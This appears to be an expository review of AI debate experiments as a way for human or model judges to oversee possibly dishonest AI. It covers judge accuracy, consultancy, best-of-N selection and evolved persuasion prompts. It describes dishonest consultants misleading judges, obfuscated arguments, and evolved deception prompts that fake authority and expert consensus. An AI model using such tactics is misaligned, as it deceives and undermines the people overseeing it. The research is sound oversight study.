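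Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in obfuscated arguments. It was also unclear how much obfuscation added to the dishonest side's other tactics in free-text debates. But if the problem is general, making both debaters stronger may not solve it, because the honest debater could check longer arguments but the dishonest one could also write them. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own resources.

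### One and two turns on *QuALITY*

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) ran the kind of experiment that the OpenAI team had abandoned, with many short debates, crowdworkers as judges and a statistical baseline. They hired 14 experienced writers through the freelancing site Upwork, chosen from 24 who completed a paid trial. Each writer read stories from *QuALITY* and argued for assigned answers in up to 500 characters, adding one to three quotations. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was incorrect, since incorrect answers are harder to defend. The writers worked independently, so neither argument responded to the other.

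The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They had 90 seconds per question. They saw the whole story beside the arguments and quotations, and could click on a quotation to see it in context. For comparison, the same workers judged other questions with the story and quotations but no arguments, or with the story alone.

Quotations helped the judges, but adding arguments to them gave no further benefit. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and quotations, and 71.7% with the story, quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

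Time pressure probably does not explain the result. Judges who saw arguments took a median of 57 seconds, and pilot judges did about equally well with time limits from 60 to 120 seconds. Superficial features of the arguments affected judges' choices. An extra ten words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to pick its answer, and an extra quotation added 4.2 points. In a survey of 91 judges, nearly a quarter said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignore them.

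Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate needs rebuttals, and *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by hiring writers to rebut the existing arguments. The researchers also chose the judges more carefully, keeping the best 16 of 32 freelancers from a pilot, and allowed five minutes per judgement. Judges could abstain. One payment scheme made it worthwhile to answer only when they were at least 60% sure, and the other only when they were at least 75% sure.

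| Payment scheme | What judges saw | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if 60% sure | Story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Answer if 60% sure | Also arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Answer if 75% sure | Story and quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Answer if 75% sure | Also arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference under either scheme. Excluding abstentions, judges under the first scheme were right 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them. Under the second, they were right 83% of the time with or without arguments.

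The writing seems to have been decent. The researchers read four of the stories and rated the arguments out of ten, according to whether they could think of a more convincing one. Rebuttals for correct answers averaged 7.9, and those for incorrect answers averaged 7.1. About nine in ten rebuttals clearly responded to the argument they were meant to rebut. Still, each debate had only one exchange, and the writer of the original argument never had to defend it.

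### Experienced debaters and an interactive judge

Michael and colleagues used the same question set but changed most of the rest of the setup. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, all with at least a year of competitive experience. The others were six members of the research team and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning and argumentation for six years. Everyone both debated and judged.

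The judge begins by giving a probability for each answer. The debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. Each statement can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotation. After every round, the judge updates the probabilities, asks questions or makes comments, and decides whether to continue. The judge's score is

$$\log_2 p-0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the final probability on the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. Continuing twice and finishing with 90% on the correct answer scores −0.25, while finishing with 90% on the wrong answer scores −3.42. The rule therefore rewards honest probabilities and discourages dragging the debate out. Each debater's score is $\log_2$ of the judge's final probability for the answer it defended. Debaters never know which round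 will be the last, so the opponent may always get a chance to expose a lie.

The researchers collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023. In some of these, OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant, but the judges were always human.

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 characters |
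| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 characters |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 characters |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 characters |

With human speakers, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy. The difference was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04) and remained significant after Michael and colleagues controlled for which judges took part.

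Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In feedback sessions, participants worked out that a dishonest consultant who was asked for evidence for the other answer could say the story contained none, or could act cooperative to calm a suspicious judge. Judges learned to make their own case for the other answer and see how the consultant responded, or to ask for passages from parts of the story the consultant had not mentioned.

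GPT-4 was a much weaker debater than people were. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people, and judges rated it lower for engaging with the other side's arguments. It was also bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Judges who caught the model in a clumsy lie could tell it was defending the wrong answer, but they could remain unsure when it was honest and unconvincing. Michael and colleagues suggest that this weakness may partly come from GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest.

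"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" concludes that more skilled debaters make judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. The percentages fit this conclusion. Replacing GPT-4 with people raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy, but neither change alone is statistically significant. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 12 percentage points larger with people than with GPT-4. The standard error on that figure is about 8 points if the sessions are independent, so a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

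The judges' errors offer some further support for the idea that greater skill would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to make good use of evidence in the story, which a better debater would do less often. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge could not get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence, which should happen more often as consultants improve. These percentages come from only about 25 mistakes of each kind. Dishonest debaters would also improve, and Michael and colleagues could not count how many correct verdicts depended on a dishonest debater missing an opportunity, because they would have had to invent the lie that would have worked.

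### Does skill explain the difference?

The results may differ from those of 2022 because college debaters argue better than freelance writers, but many other things also changed.

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly college debaters |
| Length | One argument each | Arguments and rebuttals | Until the judge stops |
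| Judge's view of the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for 5 minutes | Debaters' quotations only |
| Judge can ask questions | No | No | Yes |
| Baseline | Same quotations, no arguments | Same quotations, no arguments | Consultancy |
| Did debate beat the baseline? | No | No | Yes |

The difference in baselines may matter most. Baseline judges in the 2022 experiments already had quotations selected by both sides, which are a large part of what an opponent contributes, whereas the judge in a consultancy gets evidence from only one side. Michael and colleagues did not test judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, so the college debaters' arguments may also have added little to their quotations.

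Judges' access to the story also affects how much debate can help. The 2022 judges could do fairly well by searching the story, while the 2023 judges had to rely on the debaters. Michael and colleagues suggest that the 2022 judges may have paid little attention to the arguments because they learned more from skimming the story.

There is less evidence that length alone matters. Adding a rebuttal did not help in a 2022 experiment, and Arnesen and colleagues later found that judges were equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates between trained models. Neither experiment tested an open-ended debate in which the judge asks questions. In pilots by Michael and colleagues where judges did not participate in the debate, judges were sometimes confused about basic points, and debates often ended too early because the honest debater overestimated how strong their case was.

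Some of the apparent effect of debater skill may come from judge skill. The one-turn judges improved by about four percentage points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. The 2023 judges had more help, since they learned the right answer after every session, discussed failed debates in regular meetings, and had argued for wrong answers themselves. The better half were at least 90% accurate on human debates, and the top two made no mistakes in a combined 36 debates.

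The comparison between people and GPT-4 is better evidence about skill because the protocol was the same, but it doesn't isolate skill. The GPT-4 sessions began only in July, after the mix of participants had changed, and GPT-4 differed from the students in its ability to lie and to find useful quotations as well as in how well it argued. None of these studies ran the more direct test of having novices and experienced debaters argue the same questions under the same rules, with the same judges.

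### What human debates can test

Human debaters are good at finding weaknesses that nobody planned for. The physics debaters discovered evasion, shifting definitions and obfuscated arguments while trying to win. Using human judges also shows how debate affects the people it is meant to help, including whether they lose patience or stop trusting anyone.

These findings may depend on the subject. Michael and colleagues saw no significant problem with obfuscated arguments. They note that their debates had quotations and judge questions, which the physics debates lacked, and that the physics team deliberately used tricky questions to look for the limits of debate. Disputes about a story are also easier to settle because debaters can quote a short passage, while no comparable quotation would settle an argument about water pressure. The human debates in Michael and colleagues' study revealed only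 3.5% of the story on average.

Experiments with human debaters are much less useful for measuring what happens as optimization pressure rises. Researchers can recruit a better debater, but they cannot make the same person slightly more persuasive while keeping everything else fixed, or have one person write the same argument a thousand times. They also can't collect many debates. Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year from first pilots to final results for 413 sessions, whereas Khan and colleagues' tournament of language models had about 23,000 debates. Human debaters may also not be good enough to find the best dishonest strategies, in which case these experiments would overestimate how accurately judges can decide debates between stronger AI systems. Later experiments, such as those in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use models as debaters.

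### AI against debate champions

In 2023, college debaters argued much better than GPT-4. By 2026, AI could be more persuasive than some of the best human debaters, at least in written conversation. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The 56 debaters had competed for almost nine years on average, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively, did an average of eight hours of paid research, and could earn prizes and bonuses.

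The debaters shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points relative to a control group. AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). Experiments can therefore no longer safely use skilled people to represent the most persuasive debater a judge might face.

But opinion change doesn't measure judge accuracy, because policy questions like these have no answer key. Moving someone toward a position counts as success whether or not the position is right. The persuader also has no opponent to point out misleading claims, so the setup is closer to consultancy than to debate.

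## Prompting debaters and assigning them sides

The easiest way to make a language model a stronger debater is to rewrite its instructions. The model stays the same, and researchers can rerun the same debates with each new prompt. But when researchers assign sides, many models argue poorly for answers they would not give themselves.

### What a debater prompt contains

Khan and colleagues told each debater that its goal was to persuade the judge that its assigned answer was correct. The rest of their prompt covered how to do this:

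- The debater first plans in a private scratchpad that neither the judge nor the opponent sees. In the first round it plans its case and picks quotations. In the second it lists the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument, and in the third it works out replies to the opponent's criticisms.
- It then writes an argument of about 100 words. The researchers rejected drafts under 70 or over 150 words, and banned closing summaries because they wasted space.
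- It marks each quotation for the quotation checker. Repeating a quotation brings no advantage, and the debater should point out when its opponent has offered none.
- It sees the judging criteria. Verified quotations, new arguments and exposing an opponent's misleading quotations earn credit, while unverified quotations and repetition lose it.

Before showing the debater the story, the researchers also inserted a prewritten reply, as if from the debater, confirming which answer it would defend. This made models less likely to concede that the other answer was right. For debates in which the judge could ask questions, they also told debaters that the primary objective was winning, "not absolute honesty."

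Some prompts forbid debaters from conceding. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, told every debater, "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your stance." Khan and colleagues' standard debater prompt has no such rule, but they told debaters who were revising a draft not to concede, and had consultants use the scratchpad to remind themselves not to.

### Tuning prompts for win rate

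Khan and colleagues compared prompts by having copies of one model debate each other with different instructions. They started with a prompt without the scratchpad, the judging criteria or the ready-made reply, then added these one at a time. They rated the resulting four prompts in two small tournaments, one for Claude 2.1 and one for GPT-4-Turbo. Each tournament used 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and the ratings did not use the true answers.

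The scratchpad clearly raised the ratings of both models. The ready-made reply helped Claude 2.1 by making it concede less, and the judging criteria helped it slightly. GPT-4-Turbo gained less from the changes overall.

The researchers tried giving the debater with the wrong answer its own prompt, with tips on how to deceive. Judge accuracy rose, but usually because that debater admitted it was defending the wrong answer, so tuning for judge accuracy would have misled the researchers. They went back to using one prompt for both sides, which also stops the judge from picking up on differences in how the two debaters behave. In real use, nobody would know which debater to give the deception tips to.

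Prompt tuning was fragile. Some changes that helped Claude 2 did not help GPT-4-Turbo, so the researchers had to tune on both models at once. Rewording a small part of the consultant prompt caused concessions on an extra 3% of questions. Adding examples of past debates, with the winner marked, helped little. Claude 2.1 improved slightly with eight examples but did worse with 32 than with none.

### Evolving prompts for persuasion

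Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, automated the search. They began with 35 short strategies in seven families, including logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. "You use logical deduction to win debates" was one, and "You're god" and "You lie" were others. Each generation went as follows:

1. The prompts compete in a Swiss-style tournament on *QuALITY* questions. Each pair debates four times per question, to cover both sides and both speaking orders.
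2. The researchers fit Elo ratings to the results and discard the lower-rated half of each family.
3. A language model reads the surviving prompts and writes new ones in the same family.
4. The survivors and the new prompts enter the next tournament.

After 20 generations, the researchers tested the 15 highest-rated prompts on new questions. Selecting prompts within families of strategies kept one style from taking over. In a family of deliberately inept strategies, they discarded the best prompts instead of the worst to check that selection worked. The debaters, the judge and the model that wrote new prompts were all Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters.

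Evolving the prompts made them more persuasive. Excluding the inept family, evolved prompts had an average rating of 544, compared with 412 for the same number of prompts that a model wrote without selection. A 132-point lead predicts a win rate of about 68%.

The main experiment compared two objectives. Under the persuasion objective, a prompt gained rating when it won, whichever answer it defended. Under the truth objective, two prompts formed a team that succeeded when the judge picked the right answer. The researchers rated each team with the usual Elo formula, using the question's difficulty as the opponent's rating.

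Reedi and colleagues then measured the generalization gap, which is judge accuracy on the questions used during evolution minus judge accuracy on new ones. A large positive gap suggests that the prompts fit the original questions too closely. They evolved prompts on sets of 3, 5, 10 or 100 questions and tested them on the same number of new ones.

| Questions | 7B, persuasion | 7B, truth | 32B, persuasion | 32B, truth | 72B, persuasion | 72B, truth |
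|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.27 | 11.67 | 1.52 | 3.33 | −7.11 | 2.59 |
| 5 | −2.77 | 4.67 | −1.92 | 0.00 | −2.27 | −6.00 |
| 10 | −1.08 | 4.75 | 0.04 | 2.45 | −0.71 | 2.33 |
| 100 | −0.37 | 0.22 | −0.29 | −1.90 | −0.41 | 2.77 |

The persuasion objective had a smaller gap than the truth objective in 10 of the 12 conditions. The paper's headline figure, a gap up to 13.94 percentage points smaller, comes from the smallest model with only three questions. With 100 questions, the gap under persuasion was 0.6 points smaller for the smallest model and 3.2 points smaller for the largest, but 1.6 points larger for the middle one.

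These gaps do not measure gains in judge accuracy. The persuasion objective never uses the right answers, so it has little opportunity to overfit to them, and its gap could be small even if the prompts were mediocre. A negative gap may only mean that the new questions were easier. Reedi and colleagues also report that persuasion prompts often matched or beat truth prompts on new questions. That would be a more important result, but they tabulate only the gaps.

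The instructions to the prompt-writing model also differed between the two objectives. For persuasion, the researchers asked for single prompts that were as persuasive as possible, while for truth they asked for pairs of prompts that would make the debate more truthful. Some of the difference between the two methods may therefore come from the instructions rather than the objective.

More direct evidence on whether persuasive prompts help the judge comes from a run with the smallest model and ten questions. A prompt's rating correlated with judge accuracy on new questions at 0.89. But the comparison covered all the families, including the deliberately inept prompts, which may account for some of the correlation.

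The winning strategies are less reassuring, because in one run with 100 questions, deception overtook logic, the strongest family early on, in the last two generations. The evolved deception prompts told debaters to present themselves as leading authorities and to claim overwhelming agreement among experts. Neither claim has much bearing on what happens in a short story, so these prompts seem to exploit the judge. The study's prompts also don't mention a quotation checker, which would have made false claims riskier. Reedi and colleagues warn against optimizing for persuasion alone because it can encourage deception.

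### Arguing for and against a model's own beliefs

Debate studies usually treat the debater arguing for the wrong answer as the liar. Carro and colleagues object that lying also requires thinking the claim is false. A debater convinced of a wrong answer might defend it as effectively as its opponent defends the right one. They therefore tested whether models are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe.

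Carro and colleagues collected 300 subjective questions, made up of 250 moral scenarios and 50 contested matters of opinion. One question is whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked each model five times for a clear stance and took its most common answer as its belief. They then paraphrased the questions and dropped any on which even one model was inconsistent, leaving 145. "Belief" here means only a stable answer, and they call their way of measuring it relatively weak.

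The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In simultaneous debates, where neither side sees the other's argument until the round is over, every pair of models argued both sides of every question. The overall ratings were +111 for o3, +13 for Claude Sonnet 4, −35 for GPT-4o and −88 for Gemini. The researchers then rated each model separately for debates in which it defended its own belief and debates in which it argued against it. All four had higher ratings when defending their beliefs.

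They also ran sequential debates, in which the second speaker sees the first speaker's argument before replying. In these debates, Claude and o3 had nearly equal ratings when defending their own beliefs, and Claude's overall rating was lower mainly because it did worse when arguing against its beliefs. A debater's overall rating may therefore partly measure how well it argues for things it does not believe.

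GPT-5-chat, another OpenAI model, compared arguments that the same debater had written for and against its belief on a question. It judged the arguments against the debater's belief to be clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though they were less persuasive. Carro and colleagues suggest an analogy with human lying, which takes more effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, but they doubt that this carries over to AI systems.

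The judge's own opinions could explain both findings. In the simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side in an average of about 85% of the 24 verdicts on each question, regardless of which models were debating. If the debaters and the judge mostly share the same moral views, a debater defending its belief is usually also defending the side the judge already prefers, so it could win with a worse argument. A better test would take a question on which two models disagree, have both defend the same side against the same opponent, and see whether the model that believes in that side wins more often.

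The study also let models choose sides. When the researchers described a judge whose personality conflicted with a model's belief, all four models switched sides much more often than when they gave no description. In debates where a proposer picks its own answer, a model told to win may therefore pick the answer it expects the judge to like.

### How weak liars inflate judge accuracy

Carro and colleagues could not measure judge accuracy because their questions have no agreed answers. But if the effect is real and also holds for factual questions, it would bias studies that assign sides. A debater that can read the story usually knows which answer is right. If it argues less well for the wrong answer, the judge will pick the right one more often than if both debaters could defend either side equally well.

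A prompt can change judge accuracy by changing how often a debater concedes. Suppose a debater concedes in 20% of the debates where it has the wrong answer, and the judge is right in all of those and in 65% of the rest. Judge accuracy is then $0.20+0.80\times0.65$, or 72%. If a better prompt cuts concessions to 5%, judge accuracy falls to about 67%, even though the debater has become more persuasive. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might conclude that the new prompt had made debate worse.

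Researchers can find and count concessions in the transcripts. A weak argument is harder to interpret, because the debater may be arguing below its ability or may have no good evidence. Accuracy can also suffer when a model argues poorly for answers it believes are false. If it believes the wrong answer, it will argue less well for the right one, and the judge may also choose the wrong answer.

Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY partly to make debaters less likely to abandon an assigned wrong answer. On other tests, such as the exam questions in MMLU, debaters with the wrong answer often conceded or pointed out errors in their own case, and rewriting the prompt did not fix this. QuALITY's long stories contain quotations that can make a wrong answer look plausible, especially when researchers pick the most tempting wrong answer. This makes the debate more even, but it also means much of the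 evidence on debate comes from a test chosen partly because models will argue for its wrong answers.

Khan and colleagues attributed the concessions to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which encourages honesty. They expected models trained only to be helpful to debate better on these other tests, and they said it was unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. A judge's success against a model that lies badly is weak evidence that the judge would succeed against a more skilled liar.

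Prompts also cannot set strength in small, even steps. Evolution produces a series of increasingly persuasive prompts, with average ratings rising by 100 to 150 points over the first five generations of one run, but the prompts also change in other ways. In another run, the logic prompts grew from about ten words to more than 200. A change in judge accuracy between generations could therefore come from new tactics instead of greater skill. Training a model on the judge's verdicts can go further than prompting, because it changes how the model argues even when its instructions stay the same.

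## Selecting the most persuasive of several arguments

Best-of-N lets researchers strengthen a debater in steps without changing its model or instructions, because a larger N applies more optimization pressure. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used this method to create debaters of varying strength and found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Several other researchers, including Kenton and colleagues in 2024 and Arnesen and colleagues, later set out to test that result.

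### How best-of-N works

In each round, each debater's argument goes through these steps:

1. The debater writes N arguments for its assigned answer. For N above 1, the researchers raise the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's outputs vary, so that the drafts differ.
2. A program strips out the debater's private planning notes and checks the quotations against the story.
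3. The program adds each draft to a separate copy of the debate so far, with a placeholder for the opponent: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." Both debaters write at the same time, so the opponent's real argument is not available yet.
4. A preference model reads each copy and chooses an answer. A draft's score is the logarithm of the probability that the preference model gives to the debater's answer.
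5. The draft with the highest score goes into the real debate, and the program discards the others.

The preference model was GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the main judge. Its prompt was similar to the judge's, and like the judge, it was not given the story. It could therefore select drafts that would appeal to the judge, but not those most faithful to the story. The procedure did not use the correct answers.

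In one debate, the debater had to show that a narrator named Corrigan distrusts Ildwar Gorb, a man who claims to be an alien. One draft quoted Corrigan refusing to be swindled and then sending Gorb away, and scored −0.00015, a probability of 99.98%. Another quoted Corrigan admiring the trick while refusing to fall for it, and scored −0.048, or about 95%. Both scores are high because the placeholder contains no argument for the other side. Since the procedure ranks drafts against this placeholder, it may miss a draft that would be more persuasive against a real reply.

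Each additional draft helps less as $N$ grows. On average, the best of $N$ drafts outranks $N/(N+1)$ of the drafts the model might have written, which is 80% for four drafts, 94% for 16 and 97% for 32.

### Rewriting instead of selecting

Khan and colleagues also tried critique-and-refinement. A critic model that can see the story writes several critiques of the debater's argument, a preference model picks the most helpful one, and the debater uses it to rewrite the argument. Researchers can combine this with best-of-N by selecting among several first drafts and again among several rewrites. With four drafts, eight critiques and four rewrites, the combined method takes 16 model calls, the same as best-of-16.

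Debaters using critique-and-refinement were less persuasive than those using best-of-N. GPT-4-Turbo choosing among 16 critiques won only 50.4% of its debates against unaided GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo using the best of four arguments beat the 16-critique version 56.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for Claude 2.1 was 57.0%. Combining the methods did not beat best-of-N alone with the same amount of compute.

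Khan and colleagues concluded that writing a useful critique is harder than recognising a good argument. They noted that critics misquoted the story and sometimes asked a debater defending the wrong answer for evidence that did not exist, which led the debater to concede. When a critique had five points, debaters tried to address them all in their rewrites and ignored the word limit, so the researchers cut critiques to two points.

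Best-of-N also had an advantage in this comparison, because the model that selected the arguments also judged the debates. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts, Claude 2.1 with 16 critiques beat Claude 2.1 with the best of four arguments, with a 52.1% win rate. Both alternative judges also ranked GPT-4-Turbo's critique versions higher than GPT-4-Turbo did as judge. Best-of-N therefore leads with the judge it targets, but its lead is smaller, and sometimes absent, with other judges.

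The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 1,063 arguments by the winning side in the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected. The model improved less than the researchers had hoped and still could not beat Claude 2.0. Its context window was short, so they had to cut the stories down to the passages around the quotations.

### The main experiment

The debates used QuALITY questions that every unhurried annotator had answered correctly and most hurried annotators had got wrong. Debates ran for three rounds. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300, so the judge read at most 900 words of argument in either format.

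Of the 20 debaters in the tournament, seven used GPT-4-Turbo, seven used Claude 2.1, five used GPT-3.5-Turbo, and one used Claude 1.3. N ranged from 1 to 32. The researchers measured judge accuracy in self-play matches on 400 questions from outside the tournament, so the link between rating and accuracy could not come from quirks of one question set.

For the human trial, the researchers hired 30 people as judges and kept 21. They chose those who agreed most with the other judges and wrote the best explanations, because choosing by accuracy would have required correct answers, which real overseers would not have. In the main test, they collected 953 judgements on 47 questions.

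### Accuracy with the strongest debaters

For the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo argued with best-of-16 selection, both as debater and as consultant.

| What the judge had | Language-model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | Not tested |

Debate closed about 60% of the gap between a GPT-4-Turbo judge with no help and one with access to the story. Human judges did better than model judges in both debate and consultancy. They also did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, in the statistical sense, whether or not they could ask questions.

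The human judges' confidence also helped indicate whether their verdicts were correct. In debates without judge questions, accuracy rose to 94% when Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, which left 65% of the debated questions. Pooling several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%.

Letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy. Human judges were equally accurate with and without questions, while language-model judges did slightly worse when a model asked questions during the debate. A small replication, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, also found accuracy 7.5% lower in debates with questions. It suggested that questions may help only when debaters are more heavily optimized, but Khan and colleagues' results with best-of-16 debaters give little support for that.

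These figures compare debate with other formats at only one level of debater skill, so they don't show whether a weaker debater would have helped the judge just as much.

### Accuracy rises with debater rating

In the tournament, the advantage of arguing for the correct answer grew with a debater's overall rating. Khan and colleagues also found that this rating correlated strongly with judge accuracy in self-play on the separate set of questions.

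Irving and colleagues had hoped for this pattern in 2018. Khan and colleagues called it "weak evidence" that debate would produce truthful information under optimal play.

The growth of the correct side's advantage is somewhat surprising, because one might expect selection to help the wrong side most. When a debater wrote 16 arguments for a wrong answer, the preference model's scores varied much more than they did for a right answer, and best-of-N discarded the many poor drafts. Something in the debate seems to offset this benefit. Khan and colleagues found that the scores of the debater with the wrong answer fell from round to round, while its opponent's scores rose.

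The evidence that the honest side wins through rebuttal is mixed. When the researchers varied the length of debates from one round to six, language-model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. The scores may have fallen simply because the preference model could see the other side's quotations from the second round onwards.

### Judges that took no part in the selection

Judge accuracy rose with debater rating when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, as it did with GPT-4-Turbo. This suggests that best-of-N does not mainly find arguments that exploit GPT-4-Turbo's weaknesses, since if it did, its effects should disappear when another model judges. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the three judges at every level of debater strength.

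Some of this agreement is expected, because a debater built on GPT-4-Turbo should beat one built on GPT-3.5-Turbo before almost any judge. The win rates between versions of the same model are more informative, because selection is the main difference between the two sides. These win rates are the share of debates won by the version with more arguments to choose from.

| Match | GPT-4-Turbo judge | Claude 2.1 judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo judge |
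|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 against 1 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| Claude 2.1, best of 4 against 1 | 59.9% | 58.5% | 54.9% |
| Claude 2.1, best of 16 against 4 | 55.6% | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 against 4 | 53.4% | 52.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 32 against 16 | 49.5% | 49.1% | 50.3% |

Most of the gain from selection carries over to the other judges. Some is lost, particularly with GPT-3.5-Turbo, but perhaps only because a weaker judge guesses more often. The table does not rule out weaknesses that all three models share, such as a bias toward confident prose.

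Khan and colleagues also kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and changed the preference model to GPT-4-Base, which has not been trained to follow instructions. Judge accuracy fell, and the link between debater strength and accuracy weakened. They attributed this to the judge and the preference model having different preferences. Another possible cause is that GPT-4-Base had a strong bias toward one answer position, which would make its selections noisy. Selection would then be closer to picking a draft at random, and having 16 drafts would help less, whichever model was the judge. The researchers also reused the debaters' old ratings, although changing the preference model probably changed how persuasive the debaters were.

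### Consultancy under the same pressure

Khan and colleagues also applied best-of-N and critique-and-refinement to consultants. Judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, the opposite of the result for debaters. Consultants with the wrong answer gained more from selection than those with the right one. The researchers suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones, so selection can improve the incorrect side more, including by finding deceptive approaches.

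Arnesen and colleagues object that the judge was too easy to persuade. In their account, it agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time, although half of the consultants were defending wrong answers. The arithmetic of consultancy shows how much this matters. Let $a$ be the rate at which the judge accepts right answers and $b$ the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The consultant's win rate is $w=(a+b)/2$, and judge accuracy is

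$$\frac{a+(1-b)}{2}.$$

Since $a$ cannot exceed 1, $b$ must be at least $2w-1$, so accuracy is at most $1.5-w$ when the win rate is above 50%. A judge that agrees with 90% of consultants can therefore be right at most 60% of the time, however well it understands the arguments. Debate has no such limit, because the judge must reject one of the two debaters.

The problem also occurred with weaker consultants. When Arnesen and colleagues tested an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge on their own consultants, it agreed with 72% of them before any consultancy training. Half of all consultants are wrong, so this agreement rate limits the judge's accuracy to 78%. A judge adjusted for this error rate could require better evidence and accept fewer consultants. Arnesen and colleagues therefore retrained their judge before comparing debate with consultancy.

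Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each transcript several times and took the majority verdict. Accuracy rose by four percentage points in debate but fell by up to half a point in consultancy. The drop is further evidence that the judge's errors were systematic, because repeated votes cancel out random errors but cannot correct a judge that consistently trusts whoever is speaking.

The trend line in the consultancy results also needs careful interpretation. Khan and colleagues included a point at a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy when they fitted the line. That point is correct by definition, but they did not observe it, so the slope depends partly on an assumption.

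The objection weakens the claim that persuasive consultants inevitably make judges less accurate. It has little effect on the human results, because human judges were right 78% of the time in consultancy. If consultants argued for the right and wrong answers equally often, those judges agreed with at most 72% of them. Human judges were still ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, the same margin that Michael and colleagues had found with human debaters. But that comparison used only one level of skill, so it provides little evidence about the trend.

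### Capability or persuasion?

Khan and colleagues report that the choice of model was the strongest predictor of a debater's rating. If the higher-rated debaters were mostly the more capable models, judge accuracy may have risen because those debaters understood the story better, not because they were more persuasive.

The published win rates allow a rough estimate of how much the model and selection each contribute. With no selection on either side, GPT-4-Turbo won 58% of the time against Claude 2.1. Claude 2.1 with a single argument also won 58% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo with the best of 16. Converted to rating differences, these and the other results put GPT-4-Turbo at least 325 points above GPT-3.5-Turbo without selection. Going from one argument to the best of 16 adds about 70 points for GPT-4-Turbo, about 110 for Claude 2.1 and about 215 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Most of the rating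 gap between the bottom and top of the table therefore comes from the model.

Only varying N within one model can separate the effect of persuasiveness from that of the model's capability. Khan and colleagues report that judge accuracy rose with N when the preference model matched the judge. They also plotted the best-of-N results for only Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, and accuracy again rose with win rate. Leaving out GPT-3.5-Turbo removes the largest capability gap, but pooling the other two models still partly mixes differences in capability with differences in persuasiveness.

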